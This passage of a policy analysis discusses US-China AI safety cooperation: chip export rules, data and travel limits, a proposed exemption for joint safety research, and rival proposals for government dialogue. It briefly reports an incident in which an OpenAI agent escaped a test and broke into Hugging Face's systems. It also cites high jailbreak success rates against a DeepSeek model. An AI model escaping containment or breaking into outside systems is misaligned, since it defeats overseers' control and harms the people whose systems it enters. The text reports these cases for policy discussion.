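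- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.

The rule will not affect most joint papers, because testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training one. It could affect Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad for large experiments, such as retraining an open model to see how dangerous it could become. Safety researchers there would have to compete for scarcer chips with colleagues who want to build new products, and may well not get them.

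The second change makes a neutral testing centre harder to set up. Singapore would be an obvious location, having hosted two international meetings on safety research. But if a Singaporean institution ran the centre, its suppliers would now need American permission to provide the newest chips, which gives Washington a veto over a facility meant to be neutral. Older chips would avoid much of this problem, but the centre could then struggle to run the largest models. Otherwise, the rule affects safety research mainly by reducing trust, since it adds to China's grievance over chip controls.

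### Data and travel

Chinese law restricts what researchers in China can send abroad. Companies and universities must pass a government security assessment before they export what the authorities classify as "important data", and large transfers of personal information need an assessment or other formal safeguards. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration exempted data produced in academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data. A set of invented questions for testing AI models for deception should qualify. Real users' conversations with a chatbot and details of weaknesses in a power grid probably would not.

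China also requires licences to export some AI technologies, including certain methods for speech and personalised recommendations that it added to its control list in 2020. Chinese companies have openly released many powerful models, which suggests that Beijing applies these controls selectively. But researchers cannot be sure how officials will treat an unpublished method.

Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has also restricted transfers to China of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data, including health, genetic and location data. A joint study of how chatbots respond to people in distress could therefore be restricted by privacy rules in both countries, while a study of whether models cheat at programming tasks would probably not be.

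Meeting in person is also difficult. A 2020 presidential proclamation lets American officials refuse visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that American researchers wonder "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Giving a talk on published work is usually legal, so this caution goes further than the law requires. Ren and other scientists trace part of it to the China Initiative, a programme from Trump's first term that was meant to counter economic espionage but ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage.

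### Whether safety research should be exempt

The case for an exemption is that the lists classify institutions regardless of the subject of the research. The NSF policy treats agreeing on an incident report form with someone at Beihang the same as designing a guidance system with them. Bucknall and colleagues found a similar gap in government advice to researchers, which concentrates on a partner's identity and military links and rarely considers how risky a particular technology is. An exemption could take that risk into account by allowing joint work on verification and protocols, which the same researchers rated as relatively safe to share.

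*Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that researchers at China's Fudan University also want the two countries to define the boundary between security and development. A published boundary would help cautious universities most, because they now avoid legal projects along with illegal ones.

The objection is that nobody could enforce a definition of "safety". Safety methods can also make models more capable, and a grant officer cannot tell from a short proposal which effect will be larger. A team trying to detect deception may discover a better training method halfway through the project. On weekly calls, researchers at the two laboratories also share practical knowledge that never appears in the published paper. The problem is worse in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a project on *anquan* could concern censorship or network defence.

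The NSF's experience partly supports this objection. The agency used to weigh the risks and benefits of each collaboration, but concluded that its policies did not adequately address the risks from listed institutions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the ban "commendable and commonsense" and wants every agency to do the same. But the NSF's old system covered all of science, and reviewing a small number of AI safety projects would be much easier, provided the reviewers understood the subject.

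An exemption would be easier to enforce if it depended on what the partners exchange rather than on their stated purpose, because an auditor can check whether a team used a downloadable model much more easily than whether its intentions were good. It could cover projects that use only public models and non-sensitive data, need no restricted chips and publish all their code and results. These conditions would not stop informal exchanges of know-how, but they would keep the most valuable material out of the project. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* and much of *TrustLLM* would probably have met them.

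Such an exemption would leave out some of the most useful work. Testing an unreleased American model or measuring activity in a Chinese data centre would still need individual approval from both governments. Universities would also want written permission before starting, given the penalties for a false certification.

Congress could make even a narrow exemption harder to create. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a Senate bill, would prohibit the use of federal research awards for collaboration with listed entities. The House version counts visiting scholars and joint supervision of students as collaboration, and lets the head of each funding agency add other arrangements. If either bill became law, the NSF probably could not exempt safety research unless the law gave it that power. An American exemption would not bind Chinese institutions, so the colleague at Beihang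 might still need permission to travel and might get no credit for the paper.

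## Proposals for improving safety in both countries without a broad agreement

Exempting joint safety research from these restrictions would require new rules in at least one country and probably both. Most of the plans American and Chinese specialists published in 2026 would require less change. Under them, each government would keep its own laws and priorities, while officials or experts exchanged limited information about dangerous models.

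### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI while reducing the risks to protect its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from within each country and treats a binding agreement between them as a bonus.

Officials would use the new government dialogue to share selected information about emerging threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. Track II experts would handle the less sensitive parts. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model could design a new pathogen or escape human control. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a compulsory registration and testing system, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from it without adopting its controls on speech.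 He also hopes these exchanges will ease the pressure to race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it has none in place.

Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so Sheehan would weigh the two effects against each other. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can measure safety and capability on the same scale.

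The plan avoids the problem that the two sides want different things from talks. Each government would take precautions without requiring a concession from the other, so China could not trade its precautions for chips. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only chips. MacCarthy and Schonander support the approach and would keep two more disputes out of the talks. The US would not press China there to restrict its open models, and China would not seek access to American models such as Mythos. Experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure, a technical problem that neither country has solved.

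Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, safety in parallel works best for precautions that each country would take anyway. A country considering a six-month delay to a model would want assurance that its rival was waiting too, which this approach does not provide. Sheehan accepts that his plan may not be enough.

Even so, many specialists doubt that the two countries are ready for anything stronger. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, saying that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

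### American proposals for the official dialogue

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately moderating the speed of AI development so that people can keep control of it. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes this theme from an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The think tank proposed five results for the September talks, and the governments delivered about one and a half of them.

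| Proposed result | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slower development | Nothing |
| A regular working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace | A regular dialogue, with no mention of pace |
| A declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control | Nothing |
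| A presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | Nothing on pacing |

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, had demanded that the talks separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress borrowed this wording to address the two countries' differing concepts, and suggested starting with a narrow definition of security threats. It also wanted American officials to brief the Chinese delegation on an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A real case would help, but the two sides could still disagree about others. For example, American officials might call distillation a security threat while China called it competition.

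The proposal to publish research is the most doubtful. The think tank argues that better alignment and control give no country a lasting advantage, and that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build the methods into their open models. That is plausible for a method of detecting deception. But a general promise to publish would also cover techniques that make models more useful, so Sheehan's case-by-case judgement seems safer.

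Kimmel, the former diplomat, is more concerned with how to run the talks. He would begin with a working group on one or two subjects, such as chemical and biological misuse, where the two governments' interests generally align. Officials would first share the incidents and risks they had observed and what they had learned, then move on to technical cooperation. Export controls would stay in the economic talks. Kimmel also wants Washington to ask companies, scientists and safety groups for public comments, as it did in 2026 for a planned US-China trade board, because they have much of the expertise governments lack.

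Choosing subjects that both governments already take seriously avoids the problem of their differing priorities, but it can leave out the danger that many of the scientists in the unofficial dialogues fear most. That danger, loss of control, is not among the leading topics in Kimmel's poll.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that the two countries differ in what they can offer each other, and that China has to invest in its own technical capacity for cooperation to be worthwhile. They cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. The DeepSeek version tested dates from May 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer Chinese models.

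Knight and Singer propose that experts share methods of looking for dangers but keep the findings private. For example, experts could compare ways of using one model to attack another without revealing the prompts that worked. Knight and Singer would include researchers who work outside government but close to it, including members of CnAISDA, China's network of safety institutions. They suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could keep the discussion going when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

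### Chinese proposals

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also rejects a grand bargain. In May she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China, and recommended narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Her September article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, divides the work into three parts:

- On misuse by non-state actors, the governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI.
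- On malfunctions, a joint technical working group could meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways to classify risks.
- On effects on society, officials could discuss children's safety, jobs and education, which Xiao thinks may be the least sensitive subjects.

Xiao considers the main obstacles political, so she makes requests that the American authors mostly leave out. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also wants safe places to meet, online or in third countries, and assurance that taking part will not make it harder for researchers to travel later. These requests are much smaller than the relief from chip controls that China sought in Geneva. The United States has not met even the first, since the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November, when the next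 AI session was due.

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. An American negotiator can do little with such a general request. The requests about timing and travel are more useful because each side could tell whether the other had met them.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes a shared way of classifying and grading risks that many other countries could accept. On military AI, he would build on existing principles and avoid rushing into substantive talks. Track II experts could start by considering which other strategic weapons the nuclear pledge might cover.

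The rest of Sun's agenda is much broader than the American ones and includes unemployment, legal responsibility for harm, and pilot projects through the United Nations on disasters, infectious disease and farming. These projects would give developing countries a reason to support the dialogue, which matters to Beijing, though an American safety researcher could object that better crop forecasts do nothing to make a frontier model safer. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists that AI governance must not become a closed club, and warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on open models and scientific exchange.

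After Xi's visit to Washington, the state media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) took up the subject in *摘下中美AI合作"低垂的果实"* ("Picking the Low-Hanging Fruit of China-US AI Cooperation"), interviewing AI specialists in the San Francisco area and Xiao in China. The "low-hanging fruit" is the incident channel and joint efforts to keep AI from terrorists. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, and that the two sides had mainly stated their positions and concerns and planned to discuss specific problems in November.

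Yuyuan Tantian lists three next steps: the governments would agree on how to classify and grade risks, set rules for reporting incidents, and give China and other countries a larger role in the discussion. The reporting rules would include deadlines and a response to any failure to report, which is stricter than anything in the American proposals and fits poorly with the idea of starting with the easiest steps. The account also complains that the Western safety community is a small elite with few Chinese members, and doubts that other countries will accept rules written without China.

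The same account had been much harsher before the September talks. It accused Washington of trying to make its own "safety boundaries" the world's default rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. It also wanted the United States to investigate its own companies and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, for example, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. After the summit, the account still complained about who writes the rules, though in a milder tone.

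Proposals in Chinese business media have been more commercial. Zhang Rui (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间* ("What New Room Is There for China-US AI Cooperation?"), proposes cooperating on safety, basic science and technical standards while keeping military AI and chip design closed. Zhang hopes the two countries can make some of their testing methods compatible and recognise parts of each other's standards, so that companies do not have to pass two unrelated sets of tests. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

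### How the proposals would handle a test before release

Knight and Singer describe a way to test whether a new model would help an inexperienced person make a pathogen. In a wet-lab proxy study, people carry out a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. For example, 50 volunteers might work with the model and 50 with published literature alone. If ten succeed with the model and five without it, the success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. American and Chinese laboratories could therefore help each other considerably just by comparing how they design such studies.

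The table applies each proposal to this example.

| Proposal | Who would talk | What they would exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Officials, with Track II experts for less sensitive parts | The design of the study, or only the general approach if details seem risky |
| Center for American Progress | Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | How each country tests and restricts models, and when a danger justifies slowing down |
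| Kimmel | A government working group that consults outside experts | Misuse that each side has observed, then technical details |
| Knight and Singer | Technical experts close to both governments | Laboratory security and harmless substitute tasks, but not the prompts |
| Xiao | A regular joint technical working group | Evaluation methods and what each country expects before release |
| Yuyuan Tantian | The two governments, with other countries heard | How serious a risk the result represents |
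| Zhang | Standards bodies and research institutes | A compatible method, and perhaps recognition of some results |

Sheehan, Knight and Singer, and Xiao could probably agree on a first meeting. Scientists would discuss how many volunteers they need, how much to train them, and which harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. Nobody would have to reveal a model's score. The meeting would also avoid the political questions in China's chatbot tests because it would focus on one danger that both governments recognise.

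They would disagree about what to do with the result. The Center for American Progress would want the countries to discuss whether a doubled success rate justified a delay, while Sheehan would leave that decision to each government. Yuyuan Tantian's shared grades are a middle position, since two governments could both grade a risk "severe" and still respond differently.

Mutual recognition would be the hardest step, because an American official would have to rely on a Chinese laboratory's account of an experiment that no American had seen. Zhang's idea is more practical for labels on AI-generated images, where testers in either country can run the same detector on the same files.

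### The sceptics' case and the replies

Opinion in Washington on the talks does not follow party lines. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan in May, while Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that it was likely to involve intellectual property theft. A more specific worry is that know-how could leak, since RAND has warned that a hacking test can also help train a model to hack.

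Knight and Singer propose withholding prompts and specialist knowledge, and Sheehan suggests returning to general discussion when the details look risky. Both limits would help, but experts who question each other for two days may reveal more than they planned. The danger is smallest when the participants agree beforehand on what they will not discuss.

McGuire suspects that Beijing wants talks mainly to obtain technology, and adds that it would treat any limit on its AI as arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. China also never had a shock like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow signed agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing. The crisis clearly made agreement easier, though these were not quite their first agreements on those subjects,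 as McGuire suggests, because both had accepted a ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica in 1959.

Kimmel describes a related suspicion that China benefits from delay. Long negotiations that change nothing are a success for Beijing when the status quo suits it. Either government may also want talks only to look responsible or to have something to announce after a summit.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire is judging the dialogue as a negotiation. If the two sides only exchange information, China cannot use the dialogue to win relief from chip controls, although its delegates can still use the meeting to complain about them. McGuire and Sheehan both want to keep chips off the agenda, and disagree mainly about whether an exchange can do much good before China falls further behind.

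One contribution to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) accepts that Beijing may use talks as cover for its complaints, but notes that Chinese policymakers have paid more attention to AI risks since the Geneva talks. It suggests testing their seriousness on a small matter, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The United States would lose little if Beijing refused, and an agreement would make biological attacks harder whatever Beijing's motives.

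The danger of false assurance is harder to address. An American delegation could hear an impressive account of Chinese testing and go home with too much confidence in Chinese models. *MAD problem*, a press article from May 2026, reports that Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". The article adds that the documents DeepSeek published with its v4 model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories.

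Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. He thinks a long technical conversation usually shows whether people have thought seriously about a risk, which helps predict what they will do. But an expert taking part may understand the best tests while companies in that expert's country skip them. American officials can check to some extent by testing Chinese open models. Chinese officials have more reason to fear false assurance because they lack the same access to closed American models.

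Some former officials argue that the talks are useful even if China is not sincere. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" and into its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Even an evasive delegation can be informative. If China sent nobody who could explain how its laboratories test for loss of control, the Americans would learn something about its preparations.

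Chu added that talks help the United States to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to disclose less. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, proposes an aim that both governments could state openly. Each should learn enough about what the other fears, and how the other is responding, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless speed.
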